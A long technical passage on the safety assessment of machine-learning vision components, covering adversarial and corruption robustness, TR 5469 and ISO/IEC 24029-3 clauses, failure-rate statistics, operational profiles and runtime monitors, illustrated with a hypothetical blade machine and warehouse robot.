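Newer and larger models also do better on ImageNet-C. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measures how often changing an image causes an error in each of 36 vision models. On ImageNet-C, the rate is 39.3% for ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet alone, and 9.6% for the largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million images. Across all the image changes tested, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by about 13.4%, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in training data.

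A good corruption score can still mislead in two ways. First, the developers may have trained on the same corruptions they test. RobustBench attaches a note to one entry because its training used Gaussian noise, which CIFAR-10-C also contains. Second, the corruptions may be a poor match for the real world. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial corruptions predict robustness to natural ones much better than others. For the blade machine, pictures taken through a dirty lens in the factory would be better evidence than a high average over 75 computer-generated effects.

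### Whether attack results predict ordinary failures

If resistance to attacks made a network reliable in general, developers could replace many slower tests with attack tests. There is a mathematical reason to expect a connection between resistance to attacks and reliability under random noise, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) takes its title from this idea.

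Suppose camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects each of the 150,528 values in a colour image, and the network is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, the nearest image the network gets wrong is at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 · Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.23. Typical noise moves the image by about 39. If the developers improve the network until it fails on only one noisy copy in a million, the nearest image it gets wrong is still only about 0.48 away, roughly 80 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

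This calculation supports both sides of the argument about attack tests. An attack can find in seconds an error that random testing would find only once in a million attempts, so attacks are useful for finding rare faults. But the calculation also shows that a network can have an adversarial example very close to an image and still rarely fail near that image in practice.

The connection is much weaker for other changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, explains that resistance to attacks can give a lower bound on robustness to some corruptions, such as random noise. But for most common corruptions, nobody has a proper mathematical description of the plausible changes, so testers can't search for the worst one. The 2019 study of noise found that adversarial training improved resistance to many corruptions but significantly worsened performance on fog and low contrast.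 Adversarial training could therefore make a stop function less reliable in a factory with steam in the air.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tests whether robustness to attacks and corruptions carries over to new photographs without artificial effects. Networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on other data too, so the paper measures *effective robustness*, which is how much better a network does on the new photographs than its clean accuracy would predict. It then correlates this with the network's accuracy drop under attacks and corruptions. Across four natural data sets, the correlations range from −0.26 to 0.36 for attacks and from −0.01 to 0.61 for corruptions. The strongest attack correlation explains only about 13% of the variation in effective robustness between networks.

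The one exception was a test of whether networks give consistent answers on similar images, such as neighbouring frames of a video. Adversarially trained networks that resisted attacks better were also more consistent on this test. This matters for cameras on machines because a person detector whose output flickers from frame to frame might benefit from adversarial training, even if the training doesn't help with new clothing or a new factory layout.

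Adversarial training may also make some natural failures more likely. According to *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), it can increase a network's reliance on *spurious features*, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't cause it. If most training pictures of workers show a yellow line on the floor, a network may partly rely on the line to detect workers and be more likely to miss a worker in a factory that has no such line.

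The most recent evidence is from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using four ImageNet networks with strong defences, they generated 1,008 images to which two of the networks assigned different categories with high confidence, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. The four networks' classifications matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

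The first result is less serious than it sounds because the two networks always give opposite answers. Every human choice therefore matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other defended networks that played no part in generating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose unusual images, so the gap can't be used to estimate error rates in a factory, but it shows that a network can resist small changes and still place the boundary between categories differently from people.

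### Detectors for people and road signs

Image classifiers give one answer for a whole picture. A safety function more often needs an *object detector*, which finds each person or sign and marks where it is. Researchers usually score detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100%) and combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. Attacks on detectors often use a *patch*, a printed pattern that somebody could wear or stick on an object. An attacker can change the pixels a patch covers by any amount, so the scores for changes of 4/255 or 8/255 don't apply to patch attacks.

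*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests seven detectors on two data sets. Patches placed on people in the images brought mAP below 45% in every configuration, and the boxes around the people wearing them disappeared. This kind of error is dangerous for a robot's protective stop because the robot may not stop for a person it fails to detect.

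Defences only partly protect detectors from attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews RobustDet, a detector designed to resist small changes to images, and finds that it scores higher than two adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images. Even in RobustDet's best case, however, an attack lowers its mAP by 20 points.

*AdROD* (2026) compares several defences against patches in driving. On images without an attack, adversarial training on stop signs lowered the detector's mAP from 0.562 to 0.539. One defence that filters the image lowered it to 0.472, while two others barely changed it. Adversarial training on stop signs protected about as well as AdROD's own defence, which needs no knowledge of the attack, but adversarial training on people protected much less well. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a detector trained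 to resist patches on people will also resist them on signs.

These results are harder to compare than classifier results because the tests use different patches, detectors and data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls for a common benchmark that reports precision and recall for each class under clean, corrupted and adversarial conditions. The benchmark should also state what the attacker knew and how large a change the test allowed. Separate recall for pedestrians would be particularly useful to a safety assessor.

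### How TR 5469 treats attacks

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards text) distinguishes two kinds of hostile input. Some inputs break the software, for example by overwriting memory, and ordinary IT security standards cover these. Others make the model calculate a wrong answer while the software works normally. According to the clause, existing standards for non-AI systems are insufficient for this second kind.

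Under its approach, developers decide whether a network needs a defence by first evaluating the net effect of attacks on functional safety, which depends heavily on the camera, the processing before the model and the rest of the system. They also consider who could attack and who would be hurt. If the only possible victims are also the possible attackers, omitting protection is appropriate in some cases.

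This exemption needs care when applied to the blade machine. An operator might wear a pattern that hides them from the camera, to save time by cleaning the blade without stopping it. They would be both attacker and victim, but they would not intend the injury, which the stop exists to prevent. The exemption clearly does not apply to the warehouse robot, because a sticker that one person puts on a shelf could cause the robot to hit someone else.

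Two notes in the clause warn that properties that protect against hostile inputs can conflict with those needed for functional safety. On CIFAR-10, for example, the undefended network misclassifies 5.22% of ordinary images and all attacked ones, while the top defended network misclassifies 6.32% of ordinary images and 26.29% of attacked ones. The defence therefore reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of all images. That threshold rises to about 7% if the defended network is compared with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's list, which has an accuracy of 99.50%, assuming that this classifier also fails on every attacked image. In a closed factory, where attacks are likely to be far rarer, the defended network would make more mistakes overall.

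A good argument for keeping attacks out of the hazard analysis altogether is that they have no steady rate. A SIL limits how often a function may fail dangerously, and engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks or an operator lifts a cover. But attacks can go from none to many in a day once somebody publishes a pattern that works. Note 1 accordingly limits TR 5469 to achieving functional safety even when a security threat specific to AI is present, and leaves out how to control the malicious action itself. Separate cybersecurity duties in law can cover that control.

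But attacks also reveal faults that can cause failures without an attacker. According to the clause, hardware failures or noise already in the input can noticeably shift a model's output, although the changes in an attack are usually not random. An adversarial example is also a systematic failure, so it affects every copy of the network. Many also work on networks with a different architecture. An assessor who ignored adversarial examples because nobody would attack a blade machine would be ignoring known faults.

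As remedies, the clause lists adversarial training, filters that try to remove the attacker's changes, random changes to the input and combinations of several models, but it notes that many of these have failed in some circumstances. MagNet and Defense-GAN, two of the filters it names, are among those that have failed. The clause also warns that someone could tamper with the training data, which tests of small changes to the finished network's inputs are not designed to detect.

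The developers of the blade machine can learn more from an attack test if they search only for changes that could occur in the factory. They could vary the brightness, the camera angle and the position of a smear on the lens, rather than individual pixels, and search for the worst combination. If the system misses a worker when the light is 30% dimmer and the smear is near the top of the image, that dangerous condition belongs in the hazard analysis.

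## Evidence from statistics: failure rates and the size of tests

A safety integrity level limits how often a function may fail dangerously, so the most direct evidence comes from running the function under realistic conditions and counting its failures. This also works for learned components, but it takes a lot of testing.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose the blade machine's network causes dangerous failures independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). If the developers see no failures, they can rule out every rate at which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound:

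e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

| Rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ per hour (a target in automated driving) | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour (SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ per hour (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,200 years |

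The blade machine needs SIL 2. A hundred machines running side by side would take 3.4 years to accumulate the required three million failure-free hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the test would have to last 4.7 million hours. Even a network with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million hours.

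Developers can save time by counting test approaches to the blade instead of hours of operation. After n approaches without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. The number of approaches needed depends on both the SIL and how often people approach the blade. If they approach ten times an hour and nothing else protects them, SIL 2 allows one miss in ten million approaches, which takes 30 million test approaches to demonstrate. A test rig running one approach every ten seconds would need 9.5 years. If people approach only once a day, 125,000 test approaches are enough, and the rig finishes in about two weeks.

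The bound applies only to the system the developers tested. If they retrain the network to fix a fault, the count restarts at zero, because retraining can change how the network handles any other input.

The trials must also be independent. If one employee walks up to the rig 125,000 times, their build and gait are the same each time, and their coat probably is too. A network that detects this employee once will probably do so nearly every time, so the trials provide little evidence about how well it detects anyone else.

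Finally, the test inputs have to match those in use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticises the draft EU AI Act mainly on this point. It argues that statistical tests on random samples from a precisely defined application domain must be the mandatory core of any conformity assessment, and that human oversight, logging and protection against attacks are secondary.

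Random sampling is the only way to get an unbiased failure rate without correcting the results afterwards, but it is a slow way to learn about rare dangers. If one approach in 10,000 involves a crouching person, a random test of 125,000 approaches will include only about 12 of them. Even if the network detects all 12, its true miss rate for crouching people could be as high as 22%.

### From wrong frames to dangerous failures

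Developers usually report accuracy per image, but high accuracy per image can still produce a high hourly failure rate. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a network with 99.999% accuracy gets about one frame wrong every hour. If every wrong frame were a dangerous failure, the machine's failure rate would be about a million times the SIL 2 limit.

Most wrong frames do no harm, because each lasts a thirtieth of a second. Say the blade machine fails dangerously only if the network misses a person in all five frames in which it could still stop the blade in time. As with the warehouse robot and the glass doors, what matters is whether the errors come together. With ten approaches an hour, the failure rates are:

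| How the wrong frames occur | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 10⁻²⁴ |
| In runs of 30 frames, at random times | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| In runs of 30 frames, always while somebody approaches | 0.036 |

The accuracy is 99.999% in every row. The first figure is unrealistic, because neighbouring frames tend to produce the same error. The second is too high even for SIL 1. The third means a dangerous failure every 28 hours, which happens if something people wear causes the errors.

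Many systems filter the network's output over time, for instance by using the majority result from the last five frames. This removes isolated errors, which were the harmless ones, but not a run of 30 errors. A longer filter would remove longer runs, but it would also delay the stop. Five frames take a sixth of a second, in which somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 27 cm closer to the blade. Stopping the blade when any of the last five frames shows a person misses fewer people but causes more needless stops than waiting until all five do.

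Correlation between frames also reduces the evidence a test provides. A million frames without an error is just over nine hours of video with about 93 approaches. That is enough to support a miss rate below roughly 3% per approach, but far too little to support one in ten million.

### Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469

Under Clause 10.2.5, developers calculate a confidence interval for the network's maximum error. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this does not give a hard upper bound on the error rate, and it depends on the key assumption that the test data are similar enough to production data.

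The clause also allows developers to over-sample rare but severe events, so that the events' share of the test data reflects their risk rather than their frequency. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the assumption about similar data unless the developers correct for the over-sampling.

Suppose a broken lamp leaves 1% of approaches in poor light. The developers test 5,000 approaches in good light, with one miss, and 5,000 in poor light, with 50 misses. The raw miss rate is 0.51%. Weighted by how often each kind of light occurs, it is 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.03%. The clause doesn't mention this correction, and without it the result is not a failure rate. Over-sampling poor light is still useful, because a random test of 10,000 approaches would have included only about 100 in poor light, with about one expected miss.

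Under clause 9.3.3, developers determine the amount of test data from factors that include the intended probability of risk mitigation and the amount of data needed for training. The 3/n bound relates the first factor to the number of tests. The second has no direct connection to safety, since a network that learns quickly from few images needs as many tests as one that learns slowly.

### Network errors as part of the failure budget

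Clause 10.2.5 cites one comparable analysis, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They regard most machine learning as statistical curve fitting on a very large scale, so they think assessors should ask what they would ask of any fitted curve: whether the type of model is right, whether the data are representative, how outliers are found, and how well the curve fits.

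They illustrate the danger with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four give the same fitted line and nearly the same summary statistics, so a good score alone would not show that one follows a curve, another contains an outlier, and in a third a single point determines the slope.

IEC 61508-3 recommends against AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe read this as a rule about systems that become unpredictable because they change their behaviour after a fault. A network that carries out the safety function itself is a planned feature, and they argue that it can be statistically predictable. They assess such a network by analysing the model, giving it part of the budget for random dangerous failures, and then treating it as an ordinary mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour.

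TR 5469 repeats this list without the middle step, so a developer who follows only its steps has a confidence interval but no failure budget to compare it with. The budget connects a measured error rate to a SIL. If the blade machine's developers give half of the SIL 2 budget to the switches, motor and brake, the network is left with 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the failure-free test grows from three million to six million hours.

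Braband and Schäbe's own example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. It calls an object "right" if the number is above a threshold z, and doing this to a left object is the dangerous error. If the numbers for left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of this error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution. Developers have to estimate m and σ from training examples, so they insert the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals. They also add 2γ to the result, where γ is the chance that an interval misses the true value. SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.1 per demand. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the classifier, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

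This method compensates for scarce data with a higher threshold. If the left objects have an estimated mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1.96 would be enough if those estimates were exact. With 20 training examples it has to be about 3.6, and with 2,000 about 2.1. The calculation works only because the type of distribution is known, which is why Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. Nobody knows the type of distribution for images of people near a blade.

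A network's inputs arrive at random, so it has a failure rate for a given pattern of use, and engineers can include it in the failure budget. This is true even though its errors are systematic failures, to which IEC 61508 doesn't assign failure rates. With random failures, a second copy helps. If two relays each fail on one demand in a thousand, independently of each other, both fail on one in a million. But two copies of the same network fail together when given the same image, so engineers can't treat them as redundant.

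Braband and Schäbe also consider using a record of failure-free operation instead of analysing the model. They put the required time at 300 million hours for SIL 4, which matches the 3/T bound, and three million for SIL 1, ten times what the bound requires. They consider such records hard to accumulate. They see only two ways to use AI without an extensive assessment: use it where safety does not depend on it, or have a simpler system with the necessary SIL check every dangerous decision.

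### Road mileage and prior evidence

The same arithmetic applies to automated cars. In the United States, road traffic causes very roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher, its maker needs about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to drive that far.

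Showing that the car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the maker needs to test it for about six billion miles to have a roughly even chance of proving any improvement, and nearly 50 people would die during the test. The software would also change many times before the test ended.

These calculations assume nothing is known about the car before its first mile. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) note that such assessments usually ignore what is known about the car's learned components, and give Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study of test mileage as an example. Some of them had earlier proposed a Bayesian method to include this knowledge.

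In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe before the test, and updates it with the results. The obvious weakness is that an optimistic prior gives an optimistic answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces this problem by asking for much less than a full distribution. The assessor might state only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some low value ε. The method then uses the worst prior that fits this statement. For a target rate p above ε, and after T hours without a failure, the probability that the true rate meets the target is at least

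θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

This worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, where a failure-free test reduces it least.

For the blade machine, p is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the assessor's initial belief concerns a rate of 10⁻⁷ or less, the test needed to reach 95% confidence is:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours needed |
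|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with even odds gains nothing over the ordinary bound. Starting with 90% confidence shortens the test by almost three quarters, but the remaining 830,000 hours would still take 95 years on one machine. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence already has the confidence required, without any testing. Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, so the method's reliability depends on how well the prior is justified.

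For a simple relay circuit, an assessor might base the required prior knowledge on the design and decades of use. Zhao and colleagues consider this knowledge quite hard to obtain for neural networks, because the networks are not robust and have so many possible inputs. Local proofs and attack tests can't supply it either, because they don't give a failure rate in service.

### The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3

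ISO closed the vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the part on statistical methods, on 28 April 2026, and its catalogue still lists the document as under development.

The draft, dated 8 December 2025, sets no numerical threshold. It requires developers to choose one before the assessment and justify it in the documentation (ISO, 2025). If they set none at the start of the project, they have to define one during development "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is a loophole, because developers who have already measured the network can pick a threshold that it meets.

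One of the draft's methods measures how far performance drops when conditions change. A person detector whose recall falls from 60% to 59% in fog passes easily. One whose recall falls from 99.9% to 97% might not, although it is much safer in fog. Developers therefore need a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on the drop.

The method closest to functional safety is *statistical reliability engineering*. Developers set a critical probability in advance, estimate the probability that a change to the input violates a robustness property, and compare the two. ISO describes such methods as not sound, meaning they give no guarantee, but says they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples.

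Plain random sampling is inefficient because violations are rare. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10%, developers would need about 100 million samples. *Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability in stages. Developers draw random changes to an image, keep the 10% that bring the network closest to a wrong answer, make new variations of those, and repeat. If the 10% kept in the sixth round are actual errors, the probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A few thousand samples per round can be enough.

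This speeds up the calculation but adds no new knowledge of the factory. The developers still have to say which changes occur and how likely each one is. They also need a measure of how close the network is to a wrong answer, such as the gap between its two highest scores.

Under the same heading, the draft includes measures of the network's uncertainty, and treats a network as more robust if its outputs are confident and stable. A network that always output "nobody is near the blade" with high confidence would score very well on these measures, even though it would be wrong whenever someone was there.

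Two other requirements are more useful. Developers must test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations, so the blade machine's team would have to test smeared lenses in poor light. During operation, they must also collect representative data and check the network against the original thresholds, at regular intervals that depend on the risk.

Most of the draft's methods treat each input as independent, but developers need coherent sequences of inputs to assess whether a robot can reach a dangerous state. The draft warns that statistical tests can miss some dangerous sequences, and it recommends such tests only where the outputs have few dimensions and there are enough sequences.

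### From robustness to reliability

To turn robustness results into a failure rate, developers need the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs and situations a system meets in use. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small cells, estimate the network's failure probability in each, and weight it by how often inputs fall into that cell:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability of a wrong answer on a random input, λᵢ is the probability of a wrong answer in cell i, and Opᵢ is that cell's share of the operational profile.

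Three large cells are enough to show how this works on the blade machine. The situations are invented for illustration:

| Situation | Share of approaches | Miss probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, clean lens | 0.90 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Poor light | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Poor light and smeared lens | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1.00 | | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

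The rarest situation, a smeared lens in poor light, causes about three quarters of all misses. Halving the miss probability in that situation would lower the total by 37%, while halving it in normal conditions would lower the total by only 7%. With ten approaches an hour and no other protection, the network would miss somebody about once every 1,500 hours, which is far too often even for SIL 1.

For each cell, Zhao and colleagues measure robustness around the *correct* answer. To know this answer throughout a cell, they rely on the observation that, in image data sets, images from different classes are separated by at least several times the radius that robustness studies normally use. If the cells are small enough, each should contain only one class.

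Zhao and colleagues' main test case is a public challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes and the developers have to state an upper bound on its error rate. Braband and Schäbe proposed a very similar problem, arguing that anyone who can't solve it shouldn't certify image networks. Zhao and colleagues split the square into a grid of 250 by 250 cells. They also tested two other sets of points and two sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

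| Data | Error on test set | Estimated error in use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | None given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.4% | None given |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to the method's extra information on robustness and use. The results for the points should still cause concern. If the test points follow the operational profile, the error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, but for the sparse points that rate is almost ten times the supposed upper bound.

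The likely reason is how Zhao and colleagues treat empty cells. Where a cell contains no labelled data, they take the network's own majority answer as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right throughout it. This would explain why the gap is widest for sparse data and much narrower for dense data. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a network has regions of very poor performance, and suggest having people label examples there. For the blade machine, the error would make the network look safer than it is, because it could get a perfect score on a type of clothing that is missing from the data.

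The narrow bounds are also misleading because they assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, so that their errors largely cancel out. If the developers' simulated smears are milder than real ones, the estimates for all smeared images will be too low, and those errors won't cancel out.

On images, the estimates exceed the test error because the method also tests many noisy variants of each image. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and compares ordinary with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated error in use. Which network is better depends on whether real cameras produce the variants the method tests. By default, the method assumes that every variant within a cell is equally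 likely, which suits random noise better than changes in lighting or posture.

### Profiles, cells and drift

Estimating an operational profile takes a lot of data, though the data can be unlabeled. Zhao and colleagues suggest using recordings from earlier applications, simulations, and adjustments by experts. Training data are a poor substitute because developers often deliberately include as many images of rare situations as of common ones.

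A manufacturer's customers also have different profiles. In a dusty factory with few windows, smeared lenses and poor light might coincide in 20% of approaches instead of 1%. If normal conditions become rarer by the same amount, the same network has a miss rate of about 10⁻³, 15 times the rate in the example. An average over all customers would hide this factory's miss rate, so the manufacturer has to assess the worst profile it permits and state the limits in the instructions.

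The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of input values. With 250 steps per value, two values give 62,500 cells and ten give about 10²⁴, while a small colour image has 150,528 values. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and form the cells from these. This makes the profile manageable, but different images can still get similar numbers. If the compression discards the smear on the lens, clean and smeared images end up in the same cell.

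Even then, they could test only the most common cells: 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, where each cell took almost seven seconds. For the rest, they propose either assuming that the network always fails or using an average based on the tested cells. Neither works at the failure rates a SIL requires. If the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, assuming failure everywhere else adds one percentage point to the failure rate, but the blade machine is allowed only one miss in ten million. Using the average assumes that rare situations are no harder than common ones, but in the worked example the rarest was 500 times harder than the most common.

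Dong and colleagues instead choose cells at random and calculate a weighted average, which lets them give confidence bounds for images. On MNIST, where a few cells have much of the total weight, the bounds remained relatively loose.

Drift can change the weights in the operational profile even if the network stays the same. If smeared lenses in poor light rise from 1% to 3% of approaches, replacing normal conditions, the total miss rate goes up two and a half times. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the profile continuously during operation and using statistical detectors to find sudden changes. This is more practical than measuring the miss rate, because a shift in lighting shows up in every frame, whether or not anybody is near the blade. A new uniform is harder to detect, and a change in what counts as "near" doesn't show in the images.

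### From classifier errors to hazards

A network's error rate, even a reliable one, differs from the machine's failure rate. Some errors are harmless, such as mistaking a green light for a red one, and other parts of the system may catch the dangerous ones. Dong and colleagues start from the hazards and work down to the error rate the network is allowed to have.

They demonstrate this on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and cables and must keep a safe distance from them. They apply a list of guide words, such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value", to the data that pass between its components, and ask what each deviation would cause. For example, a wrong value from the object detector can bring the robot too close to a pipe. They then arrange these chains of events in a *fault tree*, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to the hazard, and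 calculate what each component may contribute.

For the overall target, they suggest the average performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that historical data on this may be lacking. Setting a target is easier for the blade machine's developers, because the SIL gives them one.

Suppose the hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that SIL 2 allows. With ten approaches an hour, the network may then miss a person in at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ of them. If the machine also keeps its old cover switch, which fails on one demand in a thousand, both the network and the switch have to fail before anyone is hurt. The network may then miss a person in up to 6 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, provided the two fail independently. Developers could show this with 50,000 approaches without a miss, instead of the 50 million needed without the switch. The network in the worked example,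 at 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, would slightly exceed this limit.

The usual scores for object detectors do not provide this kind of information. Dong and colleagues also trained a detector for five traffic signs on a real ground robot. Adversarial training made the detector more robust but lowered its mean average precision, and an assessor cannot tell from either result alone whether the robot became safer.

A detector can have higher recall per frame than another and still protect people less often, as a test with 1,000 recorded approaches of 100 frames each shows. One detector misses the person in ten of the early frames of every approach, but never in the last five, when the machine has to react. Its recall is 90%, and it always stops the blade in time. Another detector misses the person only in the last five frames of 20 approaches. Its recall is 99.9%, but it fails to protect the person in 2% of approaches.

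## Evidence from development records, system design and complete safety cases

Few developers can test a person detector for three million hours, and no proof covers every worker who might approach a blade. TR 5469 therefore relies mainly on indirect evidence. Under clause 9.3 of the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, developers make up for incomplete testing by analysing how they built the component and which data they used. Clause 10 adds evidence from the design of the surrounding system.

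Assessors judge ordinary safety software largely by how carefully it was developed. Careful development is weaker evidence for a learned component because, according to clause 9.3.2, even a well-designed data set doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

### Linking the data to the hazards

Developers start from the hazard analysis and check their data against four criteria in clause 9.3.3:

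- Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data.
- For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- For each of these situations, there are enough data and they are varied enough.
- Results stay stable when an input changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant.

For the blade machine, the first criterion requires images of people reaching towards the running blade. The second requires that some of these people wear gloves or kneel, and the third requires more than one kind of glove. The fourth is the robustness criterion, which the safe radius and the other techniques in Annex C.5 address.

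All this requires a known correct answer for each test input. Where labelling is too expensive, developers can run two versions of a system on the same inputs and investigate every difference, which is called *back-to-back testing*. But if both versions were trained on the same images, and none of these showed a dark coat, both may fail to detect the same worker wearing one. According to the clause, such a comparison therefore probably fails the first two criteria.

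Annex C grades the work on data in the same three cumulative tiers as the robustness techniques:

| Requirements | Link from hazards to data | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Record the main causes of harm and reflect them in the data | Some data for each major risk factor and for combinations of factors | Check the data sources for bias |
| Middle | Analyse the risks of the whole system and what makes its surroundings hard to learn | Pair-wise coverage, in principle | Estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with this |
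| High | Study earlier systems and use methods such as fault trees | A coverage standard chosen for each risk | Look for hidden correlations within each case |

The network could learn a spurious feature from a hidden correlation, for example if the person stands on the left in every poorly lit image.

An assessor can check most of these steps because they leave records. In the low tier, though, developers who can't collect enough training data for a case may loosen the coverage standard and check that case individually in system tests. These are usually the rare cases, and a handful of system tests is weak evidence about how often the network fails in them.

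### Pair-wise coverage on a small example

Suppose the blade machine's developers consider three attributes with three values each: light, clothing and the condition of the lens. This gives 27 combinations. The nine tests in the table cover every pair of values, with the lens condition in the cells:

| | Light coat | Dark coat | High-visibility vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | Clean | Dusty | Smeared |
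| Poor light | Dusty | Smeared | Clean |
| Light from behind | Smeared | Clean | Dusty |

Each lens condition appears once in every row and column, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one test. At least nine tests are needed, because light and clothing alone form nine pairs.

If the network fails whenever somebody in a dark coat approaches in poor light, one of the nine tests reveals it. But the network might fail only when somebody in a dark coat stands against the light and the lens is smeared. The tests include every pair of these conditions but not all three together, so the developers would report full coverage and no failures. The table contains nine of the 27 three-way combinations, so a dangerous combination has a one-in-three chance of being tested.

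Even if the nine tests were a random sample of real approaches, nine passes would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

### Monitors and simple backups

Clause 10 describes three architectures that limit the damage when the learned component is wrong. In one, engineers add a non-AI backup, which may be a simpler controller or a switch that cuts the power. A *monitor* checks the learned component and switches to the backup when it detects a possible error.

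An input monitor checks whether a new image resembles the training data. Simple limits on properties such as brightness are unlikely to reveal gaps in those data, because a picture of a crouching person has ordinary pixel values even if the training data include no crouching people. Developers therefore often use an *anomaly detector*, which may itself be a learned model. They then have to justify that it is independent enough of the component it monitors.

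An output monitor compares results with known limits or with another model. The warehouse robot's monitor could reject a depth image in which a wall has moved three metres since the last frame. Developers can also monitor the network's confidence, but this misses the wrong answers that classifiers often give with high confidence.

A monitor also has to detect problems early enough for the robot to respond. One that detects a problem when the robot is 20 cm from a shelf is no use if the robot needs a metre to stop.

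Every monitor trades missed problems against false alarms. The blade machine's camera takes 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one frame in 10,000 would stop the blade about 11 times an hour. Operators would soon look for a way to switch the monitor off. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false stops but let more unfamiliar images through.

### Limits on a learned controller

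Alternatively, the learned component keeps control and a *limiter* restricts what it can do. One objection is that a tight limiter makes the learned component behave like the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using a learned component.

Say an AI controller drives the warehouse robot, which takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it can stop within d metres if

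0.2v + v²/4 ≤ d

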